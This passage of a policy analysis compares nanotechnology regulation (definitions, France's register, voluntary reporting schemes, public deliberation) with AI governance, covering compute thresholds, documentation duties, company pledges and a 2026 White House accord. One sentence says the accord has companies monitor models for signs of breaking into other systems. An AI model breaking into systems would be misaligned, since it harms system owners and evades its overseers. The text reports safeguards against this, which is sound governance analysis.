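The 2011 recommendation also let a material qualify if it had more than 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. That is the figure for a sphere 100 nanometres across, since a sphere's surface area divided by its volume is 6 divided by its diameter. The 2022 version drops this test and excludes any material with less than 6 square metres per cubic centimetre, the figure for a sphere one micrometre across. The first sample above has about 12, so it still qualifies. If its large particles were 2,000 nanometres across instead of 500, it would have about 3 and would not qualify, even though 60 per cent of its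 particles would still be nanoscale.

French officials asked Anses how the new definition would affect the country's compulsory register of nanomaterials. In its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), Anses reviewed 10,097 declarations from 2022 and concluded that about 90 per cent would clearly stay. Three would very probably disappear, and another 106 might disappear if companies read the definition generously. Anses did not have enough information to judge the remaining 926.

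Those doubtful cases include some newer and more complex materials, such as tiny fatty capsules and polymers, which are the kind a register of emerging products most needs to include. Anses also worries about the word "identifiable", used to describe particles within a clump, because the Commission did not specify who must be able to identify them or with what equipment. It warns that companies might use this wording to stop declaring silica. When Anses reported in February 2026, France had not adopted the new definition, and EU laws on chemicals, cosmetics, biocides and novel foods still used several different ones.

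### Counting computing operations

The EU's AI Act, with its systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, also relies on a number that is easier to measure than the danger itself. A common way to estimate a model's total is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. For each token of training data, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

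Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Using 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it. The second model would probably be very slightly better, but only its developer would have the extra duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure, so an honest developer could misclassify either model.

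Computing power is still easier to measure than particle size. A powder manufacturer may need an electron microscope, and its staff must then decide where one particle in a clump ends and the next begins.

But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Counting only the parameters in use, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than 11 times as many. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most of the tests in its comparison.

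The measure also leaves out computing power used after training, though many models do better on hard problems when they run for longer. Reinforcement learning counts as training, but the simple formula can badly underestimate the computing power it uses, because the model generates many attempts that the developer then throws away.

Specialised models can also fall far below the threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left human viruses out of its training data, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It may not count as a general-purpose model either, so a rule written for chatbots could miss a model that concerns biosecurity officials more.

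The AI Act allows for some of these problems. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below it, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users, and can also change the threshold without a new law. This is more flexible than the 2022 definition of a nanomaterial, though companies near the line can be less sure of their position. Flexibility also helps only if people use it. The 2011 recommendation allowed cut-offs below 50 per cent, but Anses could not find any French declarant who had applied one during that time.

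Researchers have proposed larger changes. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued that a fixed threshold would soon become outdated and suggested one that moves as models change, combined with other measures of risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued the same year that computing power should serve as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look. This seems the best use for it, because a filter can be crude if someone then examines the models it selects. California's SB 53 uses a higher figure, 10²⁶ operations, and requires a state department to consider annually whether to update the definition, whereas the Commission took 11 years to revise its first definition of a nanomaterial.

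### France's register

France has gone furthest in requiring companies to report nanomaterials. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanoscale substance in a year has had to declare it on a national register called R-Nano. This includes research laboratories and companies that make a substance for their own use. Belgium, Denmark, Norway and Sweden also have registers.

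Suppose a factory makes nanoscale silica and sells it to a distributor, which supplies paint manufacturers. The factory declares the chemical's name, particle size, surface area, quantity and uses, and receives a declaration number. It gives the number to the distributor, which can enter it in its own declaration instead of describing the silica. The distributor sees only the chemical's name, so the factory keeps its trade secrets. Officials can follow the silica from one company to the next, as far as the last professional user. Nobody has to declare sales to the public.

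Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules* reports that the first year brought in 3,409 declarations covering about 500,000 tonnes. Anses gives these figures for more recent years:

| Year of declaration | Declarations | French organisations declaring | Tonnes made or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,714 | 1,175 | 302,347 |
| 2023 | 9,839 | 1,094 | 305,443 |
| 2024 | 8,585 | 1,096 | 299,956 |

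The number of declarations fell by a fifth in two years, while the tonnage hardly changed. Companies may have stopped selling some products they sold in small amounts, or stopped declaring them. The register can't show which, because it contains only what companies choose to send.

Anses examined 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017 and found that 90 per cent of the data on properties such as size and surface area were unusable. To make the form easy, officials had let companies answer "information unavailable", and many did. The ministry removed this option for companies at the top of the supply chain in 2022. More than a quarter of that year's declarations still had no figure for surface area, and about another quarter had an implausible one, which led Anses to question whether the companies had answered sincerely.

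The declaration numbers spread these mistakes. If the factory reports the wrong surface area for the silica, every customer who uses its declaration number repeats the error.

Even with accurate answers, officials would not know whether a material is dangerous. French law lets them ask companies for data on toxicity and exposure, but they had never done so, according to the ministry's annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026). Public health bodies had made just over 28 requests for data from the register since 2013, for purposes such as studying builders' exposure to titanium dioxide. Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program* describes the number of workers potentially exposed to nanomaterials as still undetermined.

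In 2025 Anses proposed that companies file a separate declaration for each site and state how many workers might be exposed. It also proposed that each company's safety officer fill in the form and that the register cover finished products and waste. These changes would make the data much more useful to doctors and inspectors, but they would add to companies' paperwork, and Anses acknowledged that it had not yet consulted them.

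### Registers and documents for AI models

The AI Act already requires some similar record-keeping. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested the models, including the computing power used, though many openly released models are exempt. They must give these documents to the Commission's AI Office on request, and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The Commission is to publish a list of the models that pose a systemic risk. Companies will also have to enter many high-risk AI systems, such as some that screen job applicants, in an EU database.

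The French experience suggests that requiring developers to provide documents only when the AI Office asks is a weak point. A developer that does not expect anyone to read its documents has little reason to write them carefully. The AI Office could request a few randomly chosen sets each year and check them against the developer's own records.

What officials learn from a reporting form also depends on its questions. If they ask only whether a developer tested its model for dangerous biological abilities, most developers will just answer "yes". Officials would learn more from the name of the test, the number of attempts the model had and the tools it could use. Without these details, they can't compare two models' scores or repeat the test later.

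AI regulators could also copy the declaration number. Thousands of companies adapt models that a few developers have trained, and each could quote the original model's number when it registers its own product. If someone found a serious flaw in the original, officials could quickly find the products that depended on it. They would have to check the original developer's entry thoroughly, since everyone else would rely on it, but there are few enough of these developers to make this feasible. The number would not help officials trace products made by people who download open weights and never register.

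The French register requires factories to declare even nanomaterials that never leave the site, whereas duties under the AI Act mainly begin when a developer puts a model on the market. An AI register modelled on the French one would include models that companies use only for their own research, which matters if those models can speed up the development of the next ones.

Regulators may have good reason to collect data they can't yet interpret. If a nanomaterial turns out to cause a disease that takes 30 years to appear, a good register could help doctors find the people who worked with it. No one can reconstruct that information afterwards, and in France much of it is missing because the form never asked for the number of workers at each site. AI models become obsolete far sooner, so old entries would be less useful for tracing harm. But a few years of reliable entries on computing power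 and test results would let regulators check whether a threshold of 10²⁵ operations still identifies the models they need to examine.

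## Voluntary programmes and codes of conduct

Before France required companies to report nanomaterials, Britain, the United States and Australia had asked them to volunteer much the same information. Britain's environment department, Defra, said it started with a voluntary scheme because it had too little evidence on the risks of engineered nanomaterials to judge easily whether existing laws covered them or what new controls they might need (Defra, 2009). It wanted to gather evidence before debating controls.

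Companies held much of that evidence, so the plan relied on them to give it to the people who would decide whether to regulate them.

### Britain's reporting scheme

Defra sent its proposal to more than 120 interested parties, received 37 replies, and launched the Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006. For two years, companies and universities could send in data on the physical properties and toxicity of the nanomaterials they worked with. Lord Rooker, the minister responsible, said it was "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved" (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering broadly supported the scheme, provided it did not delay research on the risks.

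By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions, four from industry and two from universities. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson 2007) reported that the department believed companies were preparing more. The total reached nine that year and was still nine in May 2008. In March 2008, halfway through the scheme's second year, Defra issued extra guidance that explained the benefits of taking part and listed the data it wanted. The quarterly report it posted two months later still recommended that the scheme's "objectives and data requirements" be "more clearly articulated" (Technology Law Source 2008).

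Defra's voluntary scheme received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from universities (CSEP Library, 2009). Defra had received more than three times as many comments on its plan for the scheme, though some commenters probably had no data to send. Nobody could say what share of the industry had taken part, because Defra did not know the industry well. In the scheme's last months, Defra paid for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies.

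Four months after the scheme ended, Defra had still not published a final review. Britain did not later create a compulsory register like France's.

### The American programme

The EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary programme in June 2005 and launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. In the basic part, companies told the agency what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards, uses and safety precautions. In the in-depth part, they agreed to sponsor new tests.

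EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes a serious effort to recruit companies. Staff wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 of them, as well as 11 trade associations, and gave talks at over 30 meetings.

| Date | Participants in the basic part | Nanomaterials reported | Participants in the in-depth part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008, the original deadline | 16 | 91 | 1 |
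| December 2008 | 29 | 123 | 4 |
| Final figures | 31 | 132 | 4 |

The EPA had expected far more from its voluntary programme for nanomaterials. In 2005 its advisers had said that a voluntary programme's success would depend partly on how many companies joined and how good their data were. In January 2009 the agency nevertheless wrote that the programme "can be considered successful", while admitting that many gaps in the safety data remained. The Environmental Defense Fund replied in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that the submissions covered less than 10 per cent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that the EPA thought were probably on sale. Many submissions also lacked information about a material's hazards or how people might come into contact with it, and companies often marked data as confidential, which kept them from the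 public.

Abbott and colleagues explain why so few companies joined. A company gained little by reporting a material and risked attracting the attention of regulators, campaigners and journalists. It also couldn't be sure how the EPA would use its data. Some companies didn't know whether their products counted as nanotechnology, and others didn't want them described that way. The EPA couldn't approach every company because it didn't know which ones were handling nanomaterials, and it had hoped to learn this from the programme.

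The EPA said that the programme had helped it understand the market much better, and it concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". This was a good argument for a compulsory rule, but the EPA did not issue one until January 2017, more than 11 years after the first public meeting.

### Codes that companies and campaigners wrote

In 2005 the heads of the chemical company DuPont and Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) wrote jointly in the *Wall Street Journal* that nanotechnology needed careful development. Two years later their organisations published the Nano Risk Framework, a six-step procedure. A company describes a material and its uses, follows it from manufacture to disposal, evaluates the risks, considers how to control them, records and carries out a decision, and reviews that decision as it learns more. A company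 that made nanotubes for tennis rackets, for example, would have to consider the workers who handle the powder and what happens to broken rackets.

DuPont tried the procedure on three materials and shared the paperwork. By March 2011 people had downloaded the framework about 10,000 times, and that year the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based a standard on it. But little public information exists about what companies did with it. Some critics thought it too demanding for small firms, and several activists rejected it because they distrusted industry's leading role. The framework also leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow all six steps and give their workers very different protection.

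The European Commission's code of conduct of February 2008 was much vaguer. It had seven principles for nanotechnology research, including that research should be "comprehensible to the public" and that researchers should remain accountable for its effects on society. The Commission asked national governments to encourage researchers to follow the code. When it later asked people about the code, the Commission found that few knew of it and that its general wording made it hard to apply. The Commission then produced a tool for organisations to check their own compliance.

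The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and manage its risks, wrote the oldest guidelines, mainly to discourage the self-copying machines that Drexler had imagined but nobody had built. The guidelines include scorecards that companies, professionals and government agencies can use to assess themselves. Abbott and colleagues think that the guidelines helped to create a strong ethical consensus against such machines, and cite a 2004 study for NASA whose designers took care to stay within them. Companies could easily accept the rule because none had to give up a product.

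### Eleven schemes compared

Abbott and colleagues assessed the American programme, these three codes and seven other schemes.

| Scheme | Who ran it | What had happened by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace guidance and recommended exposure limits | A US government research institute, NIOSH | First issued in 2005, since updated, and promoted to employers |
| Technical standards | ISO | 23 standards published |
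| Working party on nanomaterials | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | Shared data and a joint testing programme |
| CENARIOS, a certificate for risk management | Two European organisations | No visible activity since 2008 |
| Responsible NanoCode | The Royal Society, an investment firm, an industry association and a network set up by a British government department | Seven principles, but little money to promote them |
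| GoodNanoGuide, an online guide to safe handling | A council of companies, officials, academics and campaigners | Still a trial version |
| NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon | Makers of carbon nanomaterials | Negotiating a testing plan with the EPA |

They asked how far each scheme had gone through five stages: getting an issue discussed, agreeing on rules, helping people apply them, checking whether people comply, and rewarding or punishing them. They also considered the scope of the rules and their depth, meaning how much anyone would have to change to comply.

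All 11 schemes had prompted discussion and several had produced rules, but few gave much help in applying them. The rules were often so general that a company could interpret them to suit itself. None of the schemes did any significant monitoring or offered a strong reason to comply. CENARIOS included outside audits, but it appeared to have stalled.

Funding was another difficulty. The Responsible NanoCode refused contributions from companies that sold nanotechnology, to avoid a conflict of interest, and struggled when other funding became scarce in the recession. The GoodNanoGuide accepted industry money, and its director admitted that this made some people trust it less.

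The EPA had adopted a policy of requiring a 90-day inhalation study for each new nanotube product, which could have cost the makers a great deal. To avoid this, twelve of them formed the consortium in March 2010 and offered to test a representative set of materials together. Abbott and colleagues thought the consortium had strong potential. The companies that ignored the stewardship programme had faced no such requirement at the time.

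Abbott and colleagues nevertheless want more soft law. An agency can revise guidance without the formal process required to change a regulation, and can tailor it to small firms or to a particular material. Companies know their own processes better than officials do. International bodies usually can't bind companies, so soft law may be their only choice. But voluntary schemes tend to favour large firms, which already employ people to collect safety data, and surveys suggest that the public doesn't much trust rules written by industry.

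Abbott and colleagues assessed how the schemes were designed and had few results to examine. An employer who read the NIOSH guide and installed better ventilation may have protected workers even if no one checked.

### The argument that law is too slow for AI

Gary Marchant, one of the three who made that assessment, later argued in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI would depend on soft law too. He wrote that AI develops faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow, which lawyers call the pacing problem. He added that AI crosses the boundaries between agencies, and that no regulator is responsible for some of the concerns it raises, such as mass unemployment. He calls soft law a "second best" solution that is often the only one available at first.

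He acknowledges that responsible companies comply with a code and others don't, that some use one to appear to be dealing with a problem, and that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure.

He expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time unless a disaster prompted it. The EU proposed its AI Act two years later, and it became law in 2024. That took a little over three years, while the EPA took more than two and a half to get from its first public meeting to a voluntary programme. South Korea's government began work on a charter of robot ethics in 2007 and had posted no final version by 2019. Voluntary schemes can also be slow when many people have to agree on them. Their speed advantage is clearer when a company writes its own rules or when someone revises an existing rule.

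Researchers at Arizona State University found 634 AI soft law programmes in place worldwide by the end of 2019, about 90 per cent of them created since 2017. *Soft law 2.0* reports that 79 per cent were recommendations, strategies or statements of principle. Sixty were technical standards, and only 16 were certification schemes or voluntary programmes that an organisation could join.

Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* found that about 30 per cent of AI soft law programmes publicly mentioned some way of implementing or enforcing their rules. That figure uses a broad definition, which includes staff training and internal committees as well as checks by outsiders. It also relies on public statements, so it could count a company whose ethics committee never meets and miss one that trains its staff carefully without mentioning it.

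### Giving companies a reason to comply

The Arizona researchers want programmes to include incentives from the start. Their example is video game publishers, who created their own age ratings to keep the government from intervening. Marchant suggests that funders could require compliance for grants, journals for publication and large companies for contracts, and that universities could ask their biosafety committees to oversee AI codes. Governments can sometimes act against a company that breaks a public promise to its customers, because doing so may be a deceptive business practice.

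Insurers could refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, or charge it more. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, note that none of the 634 programmes involved insurance, although insurers had studied nanotechnology early. Munich Re warned of unknown liabilities in 2002, and Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London also published reports. In 2010 an American insurer began selling a policy specifically for companies that made nanomaterials. The insurer seems to have since stopped selling it, perhaps because few companies felt they needed it. Tournas and Bowman knew of no significant claims for harm to health from nanomaterials.

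Insurance is likely to work best for ordinary AI products, such as software that reads medical scans, because insurers will see enough claims to learn which precautions help. They have no such history of claims for catastrophes, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones. A rich AI company might also choose to go without insurance.

Voluntary schemes with the right incentives can reach every company, as the US Food and Drug Administration's consultations on genetically modified foods have done. The agency can act against unsafe food already on sale, and a company that skipped the consultation would have trouble reassuring buyers. The EPA also had legal powers over chemicals, but no nanomaterial company seems to have feared that staying out of the stewardship programme would lead the agency to use them.

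### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised at the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect the model weights from theft, and to publish their models' capabilities and limitations. The White House (2024) counted 15 signatories by the end of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the companies' public disclosures. Nobody in government published a score for each company. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights.

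A score of zero means a company disclosed nothing that counted, but its security may still be good. Companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The signatories had not agreed on what evidence to publish, so outsiders had to invent their own test and could not distinguish a company with undisclosed precautions from one with none.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more exact promises than those made at the White House. The group was also broader, with firms from China, South Korea, Europe and the Middle East as well as the United States. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it considered intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

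The promise to publish a framework was easy to check. By 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 that had published one. This was a much better response than the nanotechnology schemes received, although there were far fewer companies to persuade and several had already written frameworks. The promise to stop is harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached that limit. This promise is also hard to reconcile with later frameworks, such as Anthropic's, that let a company take its rivals' behaviour into account.

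A company that stayed out of either pledge lost nothing except perhaps some goodwill. The eight signatories without a framework remained on the list.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after AI incidents that summer, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check it, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

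Abbott and colleagues found no significant monitoring in any of the nanotechnology schemes, so the AI accord's outside audit is an improvement on paper. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company can presumably choose its own evaluator and agree with it on what to examine. One company could pass after a year of close inspection and another after a short visit.

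None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's reports, which go to the board. After the 2023 pledges, researchers could at least grade companies on what they had made public, but a company could keep every promise in the accord without publishing anything outsiders could grade.

Only six companies signed the accord, but they include most of the leading American developers. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, did not sign this time, and neither did any foreign company. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give outside evaluators access, so the accord may matter more for companies that had made no such promise.

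The accord doesn't say what happens to a signatory that breaks it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Companies that don't expect regulation have less reason to volunteer in order to avoid it, as the video game publishers did. Companies had also seen that they could soften the government's plans. PPC Land (2026) reports that an earlier draft of Trump's June order would have given the government 90 days to review each frontier model. He put off signing it after objections from industry, and the version he signed allowed 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order, according to Fortune (2026).

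### When voluntary rules become law

Defenders of voluntary schemes can fairly say that the schemes let people find out which rules are practical, and that a legislature can then make the good ones compulsory. On this view, it is wrong to judge the schemes as if they were finished laws. The defenders' best example is AI safety frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, other companies followed, the Seoul signatories promised to write their own, and California has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Because a dozen companies had already written such a document, companies could hardly argue to the legislature that it was impossible. A legislature writing rules from scratch in 2023 might have chosen worse ones, and would have found them harder to change.

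In *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Johnson and Bowman (2021) call international technical standards the most significant tool for filling gaps in nanotechnology governance, and say these standards later influenced national policy. ISO's nanotechnology committee had published 95 standards by November 2021, and its AI committee had finished nine. Johnson and Bowman warn that the cost of helping to write standards can keep out poorer countries and campaign groups.

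Voluntary rules also shape the law that follows. California adopted the companies' idea of a safety framework and, like the voluntary versions, left most of the contents to the companies. Waiting for a voluntary scheme to prove itself can also postpone a law for years, which may suit the companies involved. Abbott and colleagues mention the worry that businesses adopt their own rules to forestall public ones. The EPA, for example, was slow to impose a compulsory rule, although it had learned by early 2009 that most companies would not volunteer test data. It could have announced at the start that it would impose one unless a set number of companies joined by a set date.

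The accord leaves room for a law but sets no such test. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress did so, it would have to decide who chooses the auditor, who sees the findings, and what happens to a company that fails the audit or never signed, all of which the companies left open.

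## Risk research and public deliberation during development

When the EPA began asking companies about their nanomaterials in 2008, many were already on sale. Some people involved in nanotechnology wanted to ask about its consequences earlier, while scientists could still easily change what they were making. Researchers at Arizona State University called this anticipatory governance.

Doing risk research and public deliberation during development is a response to a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, people have built factories and careers around it, which makes it hard to change. Suppose a company wants to put silver nanoparticles in socks to kill the bacteria that make them smell. While it is still experimenting, it can cheaply test whether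 the particles come off in the wash, and attach them more firmly to the fibres if they do. If it discovers the problem only once it is selling a million pairs a year, it has to rebuild its factory, and some of the silver is already in the sewage.

The Arizona State researchers divided the work into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means imagining several plausible futures without predicting which will happen. Engagement means asking members of the public what they think of those futures, and integration means having social scientists work alongside laboratory scientists. None of this gives anyone the power to stop a project, so it works only if the people in charge of the technology listen.

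Foresight was especially hard for nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) observed in *Too Little, Too Late?* that knowledgeable people already agreed it would transform society but still disagreed about how to define it.

### The 2003 act and the money

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) made some of these ideas US law. It required the federal nanotechnology programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns were considered during development. The programme had to fund research on these concerns, require its new research centres to work on them, and hold regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels. The act names the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" as one of the concerns.

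The officials running the programme also had to consider the public's suggestions, but didn't have to explain why they rejected one. The act reserved no fixed share of the money for studying risks. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, of which about $25 million, or 0.7 per cent, was for the EPA. Other agencies studied risks too, so the EPA's share doesn't represent all the money for risk research.

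Fisher and Mahajan (2006) argue in *Contradictory intent?* that the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 contains an unresolved tension, because Congress wanted societal concerns to inform research but also wanted the technology in use quickly. If toxicologists said that a promising material needed five more years of tests, officials would have to choose between the two aims.

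In Britain, the 2004 report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat the nanoscale form of a chemical as a new substance, and that companies avoid releasing nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more about them. It also called for a public debate before opinions hardened, and for a government-funded centre to study the risks. The government agreed that more research was needed but did not pay for the centre. In 2007 its science advisers found that it had spent only about £3 million on research into the risks in five years.

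American agencies spent more, reporting about $38 million in 2006 for research on nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment, or 3 per cent of a total of $1.3 billion. The Government Accountability Office examined the 119 projects behind that figure and found that 22 were not mainly about those risks. Many of the 22 were research into using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. By 2010 the reported share was about 5 per cent.

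The right share is hard to judge, since a toxicity study can cost much less than the equipment for making a new material. A better test is whether regulators had answers when they needed them. In 2009, the EPA was still reporting many gaps in its safety data.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State. One of its researchers, Erik Fisher, had already tried integration in Roop Mahajan's engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. From 2009 he organised a larger study that placed doctoral students in about 20 laboratories in several countries, typically for 12 weeks.

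The student regularly met with a scientist to discuss a decision the scientist was facing. They talked about what had prompted it, what the scientist was taking into account, what the alternatives were and what might follow from each. The organisers reported that some scientists changed their experiments or safety practices as a result.

This method can affect decisions that regulators never see, such as which solvent to use. But the laboratories in the study had agreed to take part, and the people who ran it also judged its success. A student who is a guest in a laboratory has little influence over a scientist who isn't interested.

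In an annual report, the Center for Nanotechnology in Society listed "validating anticipatory governance as a richly generative strategic vision" as its main conceptual achievement. The center thus claimed that the idea was fruitful for researchers, which does not show whether nanotechnology became any safer.

### The citizens' forum of 2008

The centre also organised the National Citizens' Technology Forum in March 2008, on the use of nanotechnology, together with biotechnology, computing and brain science, to enhance human abilities. Seventy-four people took part at six universities across the country (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008). The organisers adapted a Danish method in which ordinary citizens study a technology, question experts and agree on recommendations.

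Participants first read a 61-page briefing that included fictional scenes, such as one about a brain chip that loads information while its owner rests. They met at their own university for a weekend, joined nine two-hour online sessions with the other groups, and then met for a second weekend to write their recommendations. Five experts answered questions online. Each participant received $500 at the end.

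All six groups worried about whether regulation would work. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to strengthen the Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted the public to have more information and more chances to deliberate. Five wanted funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people. After deliberating, participants on average opposed every enhancement in the questionnaire except implants that would detect diseases early.

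The organisers asked about risks and benefits before and after.

| Opinion of these technologies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits will exceed the risks | 23% | 46% |
| The risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| The risks will exceed the benefits | 6% | 28% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |

More participants expected the benefits to outweigh the risks afterwards, and more expected the reverse, because most had started with no opinion. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting more benefit than risk fell from about 51 to 47 per cent, while the share expecting more risk rose from about 13 to 29 per cent. The average score on six factual questions rose from four to 5.3. Nearly all participants described themselves as hopeful both before and after, so learning about the risks did not turn them against the technology.

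The participants were volunteers and were not politically representative of the country. About 41 per cent called themselves liberal, compared with 25 per cent of Americans, and 9 per cent were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent. The forum is therefore better evidence that laypeople can handle a technical subject than of what Americans in general would have decided.

There is little evidence that the forum affected policy. The organisers presented the results to officials, researchers and journalists in Washington in late 2008. Participedia, a website that catalogues public participation projects, judges the effect "probably minimal". *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, notes that the forum had no formal link to policymaking, although recruiters had told people that it aimed to produce recommendations for policymakers.

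By the end of the forum, participants felt more competent to discuss such issues but less confident that their opinions could affect political outcomes. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011) found in *Beyond Engagement Exercises* that most saw the forum as a research project and expected it to have little wider effect. A majority were also highly critical of the online sessions, which they found chaotic.

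Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, are more positive and call the forum a proof of concept, though both had helped to run the group at Berkeley. David Guston, who directed the Arizona State centre, had argued at a federal workshop that impact includes changes in how people think about a subject and in how well officials understand the public, as well as new regulation (National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, *Public Participation in Nanotechnology Workshop*). These effects are possible, but they are so hard to measure that the organisers of almost any exercise could claim some.

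The government was slow to act on its own discussions too. It held that workshop in May 2006 and published the report in February 2012, as "an archival document". The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public Participation in Nanotechnology* records some results, including a working group on public engagement and a series of meetings that helped shape the programme's 2011 strategies. But a 2009 bill in the US Congress with a section on public deliberation never became law.

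### Cambridge, 1976

A much earlier exercise in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did lead to a law. In the summer of 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at P3, the containment level that became BSL-3. Some Harvard scientists objected, a local newspaper took up the story, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. After a second hearing in July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

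The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager explained in a letter to the council why he had chosen laypeople (City of Cambridge, 1976). If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral members, he expected each side to spend its time lobbying the neutral members. He also expected to struggle to find biologists who had not already made up their minds, because the dispute had begun among scientists. The residents he chose included a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who worked at a hospital. One member was an infectious disease doctor, but none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

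The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board listened to 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council, which had only narrowly approved the moratorium, passed the rules by nine votes to none.

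The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH Guidelines to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, including those of private companies that the NIH could not regulate. Experiments at the P3 containment level also had to use weakened bacteria. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train their staff and report unusual staff illnesses to the city. Each institution's biosafety committee needed a community member approved by the city. A new city committee could visit laboratories, and the health commissioner could close one that broke the rules or fine it $200 a day. The city banned the most dangerous class of experiments.

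Most of the scientific content of these rules came from the NIH, so the citizens did not discover a danger the experts had missed. Like the biologists at Asilomar, the citizens left out deliberate misuse, as George Church, a Harvard geneticist then working on recombinant DNA, later told The Harvard Crimson.

But the board had advantages that the 2008 forum lacked. It had to answer a specific question, and the council was waiting for the answer. Harvard and MIT also had a strong reason to explain themselves, because some of their experiments were on hold until the city decided.

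The rules did not drive biologists away. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance and the open debate behind it made Cambridge unexpectedly friendly to business and helped to anchor the biotechnology industry there. Companies knew what the city required and had less reason to fear a sudden ban. Harvard and MIT must also account for much of the industry's growth. The Cambridge Public Health Department says in *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) that recent disputes over new laboratories in the city have been about nuisances and housing, while fear still drives the debate in outlying towns. Because the department helps to run the oversight system, it has an interest in saying that residents trust the system.

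### Did public engagement keep nanotechnology calm?

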